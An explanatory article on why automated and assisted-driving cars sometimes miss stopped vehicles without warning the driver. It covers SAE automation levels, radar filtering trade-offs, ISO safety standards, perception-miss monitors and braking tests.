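# Missed hazards in automated driving: why the driver gets no warning and what this means for safety

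## What the car does, what the driver does, and what a missed hazard is

Many new cars can steer within a lane while holding a set speed or a gap to the car in front, and a few can do all the driving on certain roads. These systems act on what they detect, and they sometimes fail to detect an object in the road. For example, a car using assisted driving may be following another along a main road when the car in front swerves into the next lane, revealing a stopped vehicle ahead. If the system doesn't detect that vehicle, the car holds its speed and doesn't warn the driver.

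A missed hazard, such as the stopped vehicle, is an object or road user in the automated car's path that the driving system either does not detect in time to act or detects but discards.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, staged this situation on a test track near Gothenburg with 76 drivers. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. After following a lead car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, the participants encountered an obstacle, which was a garbage bag for some and a balloon car for others. They could first see it from a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The lead car hid it again about 8 seconds before they would reach it and began to pull out 3.5 seconds before. By 2.5 seconds before, the obstacle was fully visible. The test car did not brake or warn the driver.

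Those timings can be used to estimate the takeover window, the time between the first cue that the driver must act and the last moment at which acting still avoids the crash. Suppose the driver brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* must start braking *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would reach the obstacle at its current speed. At 70 km/h, that is 1.2 seconds, which leaves a window of 2.3 seconds from the moment the lead car starts to pull out, or 1.3 seconds from full view of the obstacle. At 110 km/h, the windows are 1.6 and 0.6 seconds. Steering round the obstacle can leave more time if the next lane is free. A driver who noticed the obstacle from the crest had nearly ten seconds, so the length of the window depends a good deal on who was looking and when.

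### Who watches the road

The level of automation determines whether the car or the driver must detect the stopped vehicle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels, which run from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) includes "continual driver supervision" in its short description of the level. The 2018 edition explains that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to detect the hazards it misses. *Levels of Automation*, from the American carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, likewise requires the driver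 to be ready to take control "with or without warning".

The driver does not always catch a hazard that the car misses. In October 2025 a Changan Qiyuan A07 on driving assistance ran into the back of a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane on an expressway in China's Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the car failed to detect the trailer, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the official investigation named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. In terms of the Level 2 division of labour, the car missed the trailer and the driver, who was responsible for catching the miss, was not paying attention. The same division of labour was at issue in 2024, when Ford cars on hands-free assistance struck stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes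 in the United States. SAE International is explicit that a driver who stops watching is still the driver, because its levels assign roles by design, regardless of how well anyone performs them.

At Level 3 the car does all the driving within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond to the system's requests. According to the 2026 description, human driving becomes necessary "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". When the system misses a trailer, it issues no alert and the car itself runs normally, so neither trigger occurs.

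The 2018 edition requires a Level 3 user to be receptive but not to monitor. It gives the example of a person who notices a telephone ringing without having watched it. The user should notice a takeover request in the same way, and should also notice a broken tie rod (part of the steering linkage), because the car pulls hard to one side. SAE International does not expect the user to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. The automation is responsible for checking whether it is driving properly, so only the automation has a duty to notice a hazard it has missed. The user is not required to look up, though one who happens to do so may still intervene in time.

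The Level 4 design does not include even that chance. Anyone inside is a passenger. The car drives itself within set conditions and brings itself to a safe state without a human, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder when a computing module fails. The car does this when something in it breaks down, when it is about to leave those conditions, or when a passenger asks. An undetected object ahead does not by itself trigger this response.

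Level 2 is by far the most common case in private cars. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading while the two German carmakers with Level 3 on sale are retreating from it. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. The reasons given are high cost, narrow operating conditions and weak demand. More drivers will therefore have their hands free while still being the only safeguard against a missed hazard.

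### Perception, alerts and emergency braking

Perception is the part of the system that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Other software then plans the car's path and speed around those objects.

A takeover request is the system's signal that the driver must resume driving. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", and the term in UN rules is "transition demand". According to SAE International (2021), a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, which gives the driver time to look up and take the wheel.

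Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when it calculates that a collision is imminent. SAE International places it outside its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. A car at any level can have AEB, but it may share sensors and software with the driving system, so it isn't necessarily an independent check.

Forward collision warning is AEB's alert, typically a sound and a light. It signals the driver to brake now for something ahead. Unlike a takeover request, it does not indicate whether the driving system can carry on.

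Driver monitoring uses sensors, usually a cabin camera, to estimate whether the driver is watching the road. Some cars have instead relied on detecting the driver's small pulls on the steering wheel. The Gothenburg participants received a reminder to look ahead after long or repeated glances away. Those who had to keep hold of the wheel also received one after five seconds with their hands off it. These reminders depend only on the driver's behavior, so a driver who appears attentive gets none, even when there is an obstacle in the lane.

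### Limits on the screen, in the manual, or nowhere

A warned limitation is one that the system recognises while driving and announces to the driver. A declared limitation is one that the owner's manual states, but nothing alerts the driver when the car reaches it on the road. The driver learns of some other failures from neither the system nor the manual. For example, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studies cars that drift out of their lane without any alert.

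| | Warned limitation | Declared limitation | Failure that nobody announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drive | The driver may know nothing of it | The manual or a training session mentions it | The driver knows nothing of it |
| At the moment itself | An alert, at Level 3 with several seconds to respond | No alert | No alert |
| Example | From SAE International: a radar sensor fails, and a Level 3 system asks the driver to take over while it slows down and keeps driving | From Pipkorn and colleagues: a garbage bag lies in the lane, after instructions that mentioned objects in the lane | From Mole and colleagues: lane keeping loses the edge of the lane and follows some other marking on the road |

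For a drifting car, the equivalent of the takeover window is the time the car would take to cross the edge of the lane if the driver did nothing. Mole and colleagues measured this time in a simulator, where they produced the drift by adding a constant error to the rate at which the car turned. Larger errors left the driver less time to respond.

The same object can be a warned limitation or a missed hazard, depending on whether the system recognises it. SAE International also describes a Level 3 traffic-jam system that comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle and prompts the driver to steer around it, which is a warned limitation. If the system did not detect the same wreck in the same lane, the wreck would be a missed hazard.

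### What to call it

Researchers disagree on whether the undetected vehicle in the lane is a "silent failure". Mole and colleagues count it as one, since they use the term whenever the automation fails without an explicit alert. The causes they list include a malfunction, a limit that the system does not detect, and an object that the system misclassifies or fails to classify. They illustrate the failure to classify an object with the 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to identify a truck.

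Pipkorn and colleagues at Chalmers, by contrast, use "system limitation" for cases where the system does not detect an unexpected object in the lane. The term means a limitation that the maker has declared, often in the manual. They keep "silent failure" for events in which the system is not working as intended. They call the driver's response to an undetected object "unprompted", meaning that the system gave no warning.

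SAE International's vocabulary is closer to the Chalmers side. The 2021 edition defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the automation from reliably doing its part, and it excludes momentary lapses by Level 1 and 2 features that come from "inherent design limitations". On this reading, a Level 2 car that cannot detect a stopped trailer has not failed. The exemption names only Levels 1 and 2, so the definition does not settle whether a single miss by a Level 3 system is a failure when every component is working and the car is on a road the system was built for.

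The narrower usage has some merit. Engineers need to know whether a sensor broke or the design never covered garbage bags, because the remedies differ, and drivers can in principle prepare for a documented limit. But the classification then depends on what the maker chose to print. If the maker adds a sentence to the manual, what was a failure becomes a limitation, even though the car and the road are unchanged and the driver who faces the stopped vehicle still gets no alert.

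From here on, "silent failure" therefore has the wide sense used by Mole and colleagues, which is any failure of the driving system, in perception, steering or elsewhere, that comes with no alert to the driver. A missed hazard is one kind of silent failure. It may also be a declared limitation if the manual mentions it, as the Gothenburg garbage bag was. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way. It counts both undetected hazards and planned paths that run into a hazard as silent failures if there is no takeover request. If perception detects a pedestrian but the planner still steers at her without an alert to the driver, that is a silent failure but not a missed hazard.

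A drawback of the wide sense is that it puts the drifting car and the missed trailer under one name, though they look quite different from the driver's seat. A drifting car moves visibly towards the edge of the lane, but a car that has missed a trailer goes on exactly as before, and the only sign of trouble is the trailer itself. How quickly people correct a drift is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would brake for an obstacle.

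### What the evidence has to answer

A car that gives no warning when it misses a trailer may well report a failed camera within moments. Whether better alerts could help depends on why the car doesn't warn the driver about the trailer.

There is less research on what drivers do without a warning. Wang and colleagues note that most studies of how drivers take over have begun with a takeover request, which the car doesn't issue when it misses a hazard.

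Wang and colleagues think silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars than requested takeovers, but they give no count. Silent failures are hard to count because when the car misses a stopped vehicle but an attentive driver brakes in time, there is no alert to log and no crash to investigate.

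## Theory: why an object the car misses sets off no warning

A car can warn its driver only about objects that its software has already detected. Suppose a van has broken down in the middle lane of a motorway, and a car on assisted driving is approaching it at 120 km/h. Several software components must process data about the van in sequence before the car brakes or sounds an alert, and each uses only the output of the one before it.

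### From radar echo to braking

*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the early steps of radar perception. The sensor sends radio waves, and some bounce back off an object such as a van. The echo's travel time gives the distance, and its frequency shift gives the speed at which the gap is closing. The result is called a detection, which at this stage is only a point with a distance, an angle and a speed.

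A van usually returns several points, and software groups neighbouring points into a cluster. *SAFERad* (Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues, 2025), a study from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses a common grouping method that forms a cluster only around a point with enough others close by. A lone point therefore never becomes an object, even if it is a reflection from something solid.

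The software then tracks each cluster by predicting where it should be at the next measurement and matching the new points to that prediction. After a few measurements the van has a history, which helps the software separate it from random noise. Other software, often working from camera images, classifies it as a vehicle rather than a sign or a bridge. The car then combines the results from its sensors into one list of objects, a step engineers call fusion.

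The car must also determine whether a van on the list lies in its path. Brühl and colleagues, who work on automated parking, represent the planned path as 15 positions over the next three seconds. They count a radar return as inside the path if it lies within half the car's width plus 10 centimetres of the centre line. A motorway system must make a similar check much further ahead. At 100 metres, an error of two degrees in the angle shifts the van's estimated position sideways by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane.

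Nothing the driver would notice can happen before this stage. The planning software now slows the car for the van or steers around it. If the van stays in the path and the time to collision becomes short, the forward collision warning sounds and AEB applies the brakes.

### Three safeguards, one list

In principle, the driver can get help from a takeover request (at Level 3), a collision warning or automatic emergency braking (AEB), but all three may depend on the same sensors. Scholtes and Eckstein describe radar as standard equipment for collision warning, AEB and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a gap to the car in front.

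Sharing a list makes the safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose each safeguard would miss one stopped vehicle in ten. If their misses were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand encounters. If all three work from one list and the misses arise in making that list, they fail together once in ten. Engineers call a single event that defeats several protections a common-cause failure. Semiconductor Engineering's glossary *ISO 26262* describes the analysis that looks for such events.

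The overlap is often only partial, because the functions can require different amounts of evidence. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how this works in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Automatic emergency braking acts on combined radar and camera data and needs high confidence that the object is a hazard. The collision warning needs less confidence and can act on radar alone for moving objects. A driver may therefore get a warning about an object the car would not brake for, but will still get no warning if neither sensor detects the object.

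An automated driving system issues a takeover request when it has evidence of a problem, such as a failed sensor or the end of the mapped road. If perception misses a van in the lane, the planning software receives the same list of objects it would receive if the lane were empty. No rule applied to that list alone can tell the two situations apart, so a rule that triggered a takeover request for the missed van would also trigger one on every clear stretch of road. Researchers have built monitors that look for misses, but these need information that the list does not contain.

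### Five ways to lose the van

The sensors may never detect the van. The strength of a radar echo depends on how strongly an object reflects, which engineers call its radar cross-section. Scholtes and Eckstein note that pedestrians and two-wheelers reflect much less than cars and trucks, and that a car reflects best when the radar faces it squarely from the front, back or side. A vehicle that has spun and stopped at an angle is therefore harder to detect than one parked straight. The radar beam may pass over a flat trailer, and a dip or crest in the road can put the van outside the sensor's field of view. Heavy rain also weakens the echo. Cameras have limitations too, and Ford warns in its manual that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night.

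Alternatively, the radar may detect the van and the software may discard the echo. Scholtes and Eckstein state that radar can detect stationary objects. Software often ignores those detections, especially if the object has not moved before, because bridges and signs over the road are stationary too. It identifies stationary objects by subtracting the car's own speed from the measured speed, which gives zero for anything fixed to the ground. A car that brakes to a halt in view of the radar has a history of movement, so the software is more likely to keep tracking it. A van that was already standing when the radar first detected it has no such history, as when a lead car swerves aside and reveals it.

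Some manuals declare these misses as limitations of the system. Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* warns that above about 30 km/h, when the target changes from a moving vehicle to a stationary one, the system ignores the stationary vehicle and accelerates to the stored speed. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* gives much the same warning and applies it to the company's lane-steering function too. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control* lists stopped vehicles among the things the sensor "cannot detect". Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control does not slow for never-moving vehicles.

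Errors in classification and tracking can remove an object that has passed the filters. If the software labels the van as an overhead sign, the car has no reason to brake for it. Position errors have a similar effect. Scholtes and Eckstein describe reflections that jump from the back of a truck to its cab, which makes the truck appear further away than it is. Frequent changes of label are most harmful when an object is crossing the road. Software may use an object's type and recent movement to predict its path, and if each new label starts a new history, the software never has enough history to predict a path into the car's lane. This happened in 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, before an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle.

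Some detections are correct but come too late. Clustering and tracking take several measurements, and in the recordings that Brühl and colleagues used, measurements came about 0.09 seconds apart. At 120 km/h the car covers three metres in that time, so it travels about 15 metres while the system waits for five consistent measurements. That delay is tolerable if the van comes into view at 200 metres, but much less tolerable at 60. In one of the fatal Ford crashes of 2024, according to the NTSB, the system first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact. That was too late to act on, so the stopped car still counts as a missed hazard.

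The last possibility is that something blinds the sensor and the system does not detect it. Scholtes and Eckstein mention damage, dirt and coverings that block a radar or shorten its range. Complete blindness should be fairly easy to detect, since even the guard rails disappear from the data. Partial blindness is harder to detect because the sensor still appears to work normally. If glare or spray cuts its range to 50 metres, it still picks up nearby objects and lane markings, but 50 metres is too short to stop from 120 km/h, even with excellent brakes on a dry road. Some cars, including Tesla's, have degradation detection, software that checks whether the sensors can still see well enough and alerts the driver if not. The alert can help only if the software detects the loss of range before the car reaches an obstacle.

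### Why engineers filter at all

A car can discard a correct detection of a stopped van because harmless stationary objects are far more common than stopped vehicles, although to the driver this looks like an obvious mistake.

Suppose, using invented but moderate figures, that a car's radar detects one harmless stationary object per kilometre that could be in the lane, and that the software brakes for 0.1% of these because it wrongly judges them dangerous. Suppose also that the car meets one real stopped vehicle every 50,000 km. Over that distance, the software judges 99.9% of the 50,000 harmless objects correctly but still brakes for the other 50, which is 50 false brakings for each real hazard. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would experience 15 false brakings a year and meet a real stopped vehicle about once every three years.

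The number of false brakings per real hazard is the product of three quantities: objects per kilometre, the share of objects wrongly judged dangerous, and the kilometres between real hazards. For the software in the example to brake falsely only once per real hazard, it could misjudge only one object in 50,000. If stopped vehicles became rarer, the ratio would rise even if the software stayed the same.

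Many objects on real roads can cause such errors. According to Scholtes and Eckstein, automotive radar has a narrow vertical field of view, which makes it hard to tell a bridge from an obstacle underneath it. They also list drink cans, manhole covers and guard rails as sources of false detections. Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, searched its driving data for emergency braking in which the human did not intervene and found ten events. Overhead structures had triggered two of them, and a plastic container and a metal plate had triggered two more. Ten events are too few to give a rate, but they match the theory.

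Radar sometimes detects an object at a position where there is none. Kopp, Kellner and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data*, trace these ghost detections to signals that bounce under a vehicle, travel back and forth between the car and another object, or reflect off guard rails and concrete walls. Ghosts can appear in groups and at similar places in several consecutive measurements. Ghosts that do so pass through grouping and tracking, which are partly meant to filter out noise.

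Filtering radar points by the strength of the echo removes much of the noise, but it can also remove points that come from people. Brühl and colleagues measured this on 92 km of recorded driving. The recordings contained hardly any dangerous moments, so the researchers changed the car's planned path in software so that it led to real pedestrians and cyclists in the recordings. This gave them 187,106 radar points from people in the path. Their strictest filter kept 1.44% of all radar points and deleted 99% of the points from those people. That 99% is not the share of people missed, because each person returns many points. The filter setting was also deliberately aggressive, the speeds were low, and little can be inferred from the result about vans on motorways. The result does show how filtering by signal strength can remove the weakly reflecting objects that most need protection.

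Brühl and colleagues describe Level 2 perception as allowing an occasional missed object in order to keep false braking rare. False braking is dangerous as well as uncomfortable, because a car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind.

Requiring two sensors to agree also reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose radar and camera err independently, each mistaking 0.1% of harmless objects for hazards and recognising 90% of real stopped vehicles. If the car brakes only when both agree, false brakings fall from 50 per 50,000 km to one per million km. But misses nearly double, from 10% to 19%, because both sensors recognise only 81% of the stopped vehicles. A design that brakes when either sensor reports a hazard would miss only 1%, but it would brake falsely about 100 times per 50,000 km.

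Better methods can improve this trade-off. Brühl and colleagues propose dropping the strength filter only around points in or near the planned path. In one setup, this left 74.8% fewer dangerous points unclustered than a moderate filter did. Their method flagged 95% of the points from people in the path, but fewer than 4% of all the points it flagged came from such people. Flagging a point only adds some processing, so that proportion is acceptable for choosing which points to check again, but it is too low for triggering emergency braking.

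### How much road a warning needs

Suppose now that perception works and the van is on the list. Whether a takeover request would help depends on distance. A driver who responds after *t* seconds and then brakes at a rate *a* from speed *v* needs

distance = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. The first term is the road covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), with a response time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second every second, the terms are 83 and 79 metres, or about 163 metres together.

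The 2.5-second response time is an assumption. Mole and colleagues review earlier laboratory work in which drivers took roughly one to two seconds to respond to silent steering failures that obviously called for action. A Level 3 driver who is reading has to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, so 2.5 seconds is optimistic. A designer might prefer to give ten seconds' notice, which means issuing the request when the van is 333 metres away.

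| | From 80 km/h | From 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes by itself after 0.2 seconds | 40 m | 86 m |
| The driver brakes after 2.5 seconds | 91 m | 163 m |
| The car gives ten seconds' notice | 222 m | 333 m |

The 0.2 seconds in the first row is the time the NTSB allows, in a similar calculation, for brakes to reach full force. This row is for a car that has already recognised the hazard.

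The clear view ahead on a road is often shorter than 333 metres. At the site of one of the Ford crashes, a curve on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, the NTSB calculated an unobstructed line of sight of at least 524 feet (160 metres). At its speed, the Ford would cover that distance in about five seconds. Any sensor on the car that needed a direct view would have had much the same limit, however good it was.

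Traffic shortens the view further. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, includes tests in which a lead vehicle pulls aside and reveals a slower vehicle two or three seconds before impact. If the stationary van comes into view three seconds before impact at 120 km/h, it is 100 metres away. A car that recognises it at once and brakes by itself stops in time, but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond hits it at about 107 km/h. With two seconds, automatic braking can't prevent the crash, but it cuts the impact speed to about 59 km/h.

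A takeover request is therefore unsuitable for many obstacles that the car does detect. It suits problems that the system can foresee, such as the end of the mapped road. If a stopped vehicle appears at 100 metres, the car has to brake by itself, and any alert to the driver only supplements the braking. False alarms then become a problem again, because automatic braking requires high confidence in the detection, and the car travels 33 metres in each second it takes to reach that confidence.

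### Faults and insufficiencies

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) separate the broken radar from the working one whose software discards the van.

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems. It covers both random hardware failures and systematic faults such as software bugs. A car can detect many faults itself because the correct result is known in advance. For example, a processor can run a calculation with a known answer, and a control unit can check that a camera still delivers images at the expected rate. Semiconductor Engineering's glossary calls the time between such checks the "diagnostic test interval". A failed check is evidence of a fault, so the car can issue an alert.

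ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when there is no such fault, a subject it calls the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the current edition, lists "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment" among the causes of such hazards. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be in the specification, for instance if nobody specified what the car should do about an overturned truck, or in performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of errors in driving automation, gives an object detector with an insufficient detection rate as an example of a performance insufficiency. A triggering condition, such as an unlit trailer in the dark, turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

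*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns the car's components, from SOTIF, which concerns its surroundings. This distinction explains why self-diagnosis usually cannot catch a missed hazard. The car can test its processor against a known answer, but on the road it has no known answer for what is in the lane. If the filter discards the van while working as designed, every internal check passes.

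The line between functional insufficiencies and faults is not perfectly clear. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, and justifies a separate standard because they need different measures. Some insufficiencies can also be detected. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), a draft of the same standard, provides for a fallback by the driver or the system when the system detects an insufficiency. It also mentions a sensor blocked by ice, which a car can warn about if it can recognise the ice.

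*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the split because makers must keep two sets of analyses consistent, and it finds no clear way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept when sensor readings are noisy. It also objects that, for Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole car into performance targets for each component but is vague about how. A maker may therefore accept a certain number of crashes per million kilometres and still have no agreed method for working out how many stopped vehicles like the van the radar can be allowed to miss.

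### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. The difficult area is that of unknown hazardous scenarios, which no engineer has yet identified and in which the car would behave dangerously. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how developers try to discover these scenarios and then change the system so that they become safe.

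A stopped van revealed when the lead car swerves is a known hazardous scenario, since carmakers describe it in their manuals. They can therefore redesign the filter, restrict the system to lower speeds or instruct the driver. Their knowledge does not produce a warning on the road, because the van is still missing from the approaching car's list of objects. An overturned truck with its roof facing traffic may once have been an unknown scenario for some system, and the driver using that system would have had neither an alert nor a mention in the manual.

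Developers cannot directly test a scenario they have not listed. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 calls for developers to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Such testing takes a lot of driving when the obstacle is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than one stopped vehicle in a hundred, testers need about 300 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 50,000 km, that is 15 million km. Even 300 encounters might not include an overturned truck, and a major software change could require testers to start again.

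Scholtes and Eckstein report that driving very long distances has proved insufficient for validation, and that German research projects have turned to staged scenarios. These are far cheaper, but somebody has to think of each one. In 2021, most of this work focused on how the car plans and acts, and largely left out sensing errors.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that the car must deal with insufficiencies while driving because engineers address them less systematically at the design stage than they address faults. ISO 21448 also provides for manufacturers to monitor incidents after cars go on sale. Monitoring can reveal scenarios that nobody listed, but not when an attentive driver prevents the crash and the miss leaves no record.

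## Laboratory and track tests: what cars miss and whether they can notice it

A car cannot find a missed van by checking its own list of objects, but while driving it also has the raw sensor data, its detection software's internal calculations, and the object lists from a moment earlier. Researchers have built monitors that use this information to estimate whether the software has just missed something, and have tested them on recorded drives. For cars on sale, the evidence comes mainly from test tracks, where testers drive at a target and see whether the car stops.

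### No box, no confidence score

An object detector is usually a neural network that draws boxes around things in a camera image or lidar scan. It gives each box a label and a confidence score, and the software drops boxes with low scores. Warning the driver whenever confidence is low might work for a van whose box scored just under the cut-off. But if the network never drew a box around the van, the van has no score, and the scores on the other boxes describe other objects.

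In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested confidence as a warning signal. They took the highest confidence score in each lidar scan and treated a low value as a sign of a miss. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a scan with a miss looks more suspicious than a scan without one. The result was 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest this is probably because scans with misses tend to show more objects, which raises the highest score.

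Confidence scores can still show that a scene is difficult. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a classifier on the scores from camera images as a baseline for their own method. It reached between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same measure. Fog, for instance, might lower the scores of everything in view. A monitor could detect that drop, but the drop would not show whether a van was missing from the list.

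### Looking for a miss by comparison

Some monitors estimate how uncertain the detector is. The software runs the detector several times with small random changes, or runs several separately trained detectors, and compares the boxes. If a box around the van appears in only some runs, the software flags that part of the lane. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) lists such probabilistic methods as one of three main families of monitor. These methods take extra computing time, and they fail when every run misses the van. That is quite likely if all the detectors were trained on the same footage and it contained few vans like this one.

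Another kind of monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the training data. As a network processes a scan, its layers produce numbers called activations, which roughly describe the scene. Developers store the activations from many scans, and on the road the monitor measures how far the current scan's activations are from the stored ones. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a simple version that used the average distance to the 50 most similar training scans in which the detector had missed nothing. It flagged 66% of the scans with a miss, but also 50.5% of those without one. The monitor errs partly because an unfamiliar scene need not contain a miss. A detector may find a strangely painted van but miss an ordinary one half hidden behind a truck.

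A car with radar and cameras can also compare the two sensors' object lists before it combines them. For each radar object in the planned path, the software looks for a camera object in the same place and raises a flag if it finds none. In the invented example used earlier, a car that required both sensors to agree missed 19 of every 100 stopped vehicles. Exactly one sensor had recognised 18 of those 19, so this check would catch them. It would also flag about 100 harmless objects per 50,000 km. Real sensors would probably do worse because their errors are not independent; heavy rain, for example, can impair both. The check is also useless if the radar software has already discarded the van's echo for being stationary. Yatbaz and colleagues also point out that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production cars.

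Monitors can also check for inconsistencies over time. A vehicle 60 metres ahead cannot vanish in a moment, so if its box disappears while it should still be in view, something has probably gone wrong. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses the case of a stopped car ahead. The tracking software there loses an object after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. Assuming ten images a second, those five misses last half a second, so a monitor would have to react to the earlier misses to be of much use. This check also requires the detector to have found the vehicle at least once. If a lead car swerves aside and reveals a van that the detector never finds, there is no track to compare.

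Developers can also run such checks on recordings. *Failing to Learn* (2017) searches unlabelled footage from test cars for objects that the detector missed. This search is useful partly because test drivers flag the opposite error more easily. They are likely to notice when a car stops or swerves for an object that isn't there.

### A second network that predicts the misses

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a separate network to raise an alarm when a traffic-sign detector missed a sign. Developers have built later monitors in much the same way. They run the detector over footage in which people have marked the objects, and label each frame according to whether the detector missed anything. They then train the monitor to predict that label from the detector's activations, which are the only input it needs on the road.

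Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor of this type for lidar, using nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They counted a scan as a miss if any road user in a corridor ahead of the car, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide, had no matching detection within 3 metres. Their monitor reduces the activations to a few statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and examines four consecutive scans together, because misses often develop gradually as something blocks the view.

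They tested the monitor on 6,019 scans, 918 of which contained a miss. At its standard setting, it flagged 66% of the scans with a miss and 37% of the scans without one. A more sensitive setting catches more misses but raises more false alarms:

| Scans with a miss that the monitor flags | Scans without a miss that it also flags | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 2.7 |
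| 80% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 64% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 76% | 4.4 |

The last column is calculated from the numbers of scans with and without a miss. At two scans per second, even the standard setting would wrongly flag about 38 scans a minute. Examining four scans instead of one helped only a little, lowering the false-alarm rate at the most sensitive of these settings from 82% to 76%.

The proportion of false alarms would be even higher on real roads, because missed hazards in the car's own lane are much rarer than one scan in seven. The corridor is about three lanes wide, and a detection slightly out of place counted as a miss, so many of the 918 scans contained nothing that would have endangered the car. The corridor is also short for a motorway. From 120 km/h, a car that brakes by itself needs about 86 metres to stop, so an alarm about an object 50 metres away would come too late to prevent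 the crash.

Keser and Knoll tested their monitor on camera images from two other driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, with two common detectors. The monitor combines activations from several layers of the detector and learns which layers to rely on. Depending on the dataset and the detector, it failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images in which the detector had missed something. The 3% result comes from the combination with the lowest AUROC, 0.72, which suggests that the monitor raised a great many alarms. They do not report how many images without a miss it flagged, but their F1 score, which combines the share of misses caught with the share of alarms that are correct, implies that about 31% of the alarms were false. That figure depends on how many images contained a miss, so it isn't comparable with the lidar results. In the 21% case, an older method that used only the last layer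 failed to flag just 6%, though it was worse overall at separating images with a miss from those without.

Both monitors were trained only on road users. Yatbaz and colleagues used eight types, from cars to pedestrians, while Keser and Knoll merged theirs into two groups, vehicles and people. If the detector missed a garbage bag or a fallen ladder, the training data did not include that miss, so the monitor was not trained to flag it.

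It is also unclear how a car should respond to an alarm. Keser and Knoll mention takeover requests and manoeuvres that bring the car to a safe state. But both monitors assess a whole frame and do not locate the missed object, so an alerted driver would not know where to look. After a few dozen false alerts in the first minute, most drivers would presumably stop looking. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight supplement to other evidence and advise against using it alone. A car could perhaps slow slightly or keep a longer gap when several signals indicate a problem, since slowing unnecessarily by 5 km/h does little harm. Judging by these results, though, the monitors are far from accurate enough to warn a driver of a single missed van.

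### Production cars driven at targets

Track tests don't require access to the car's software. At the Virginia track of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, a tester drives at the target much as a distracted driver would (*Crash prevention technology shows 'huge potential'*, Michigan Public, 2024).

The American motoring organisation AAA (2024) compared AEB in cars from the 2017 and 2018 model years with AEB in 2024 models. In runs at 12, 25 and 35 mph (19, 40 and 56 km/h), the older cars avoided 51% of the collisions and the 2024 models avoided all of them, according to *AutoConnectedCar's Automatic emergency braking is improving but not at high speeds yet* (2024). AAA also tested at 45 and 55 mph, and concluded that the systems still need significant work at higher speeds.

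A faster car has to recognise the target from much further away to stop in time. With the braking assumptions used earlier, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 35 mph and 48 metres from 55 mph. A system that first recognises a stopped car at 30 metres would therefore pass every run at 35 mph and fail every run at 55 mph.

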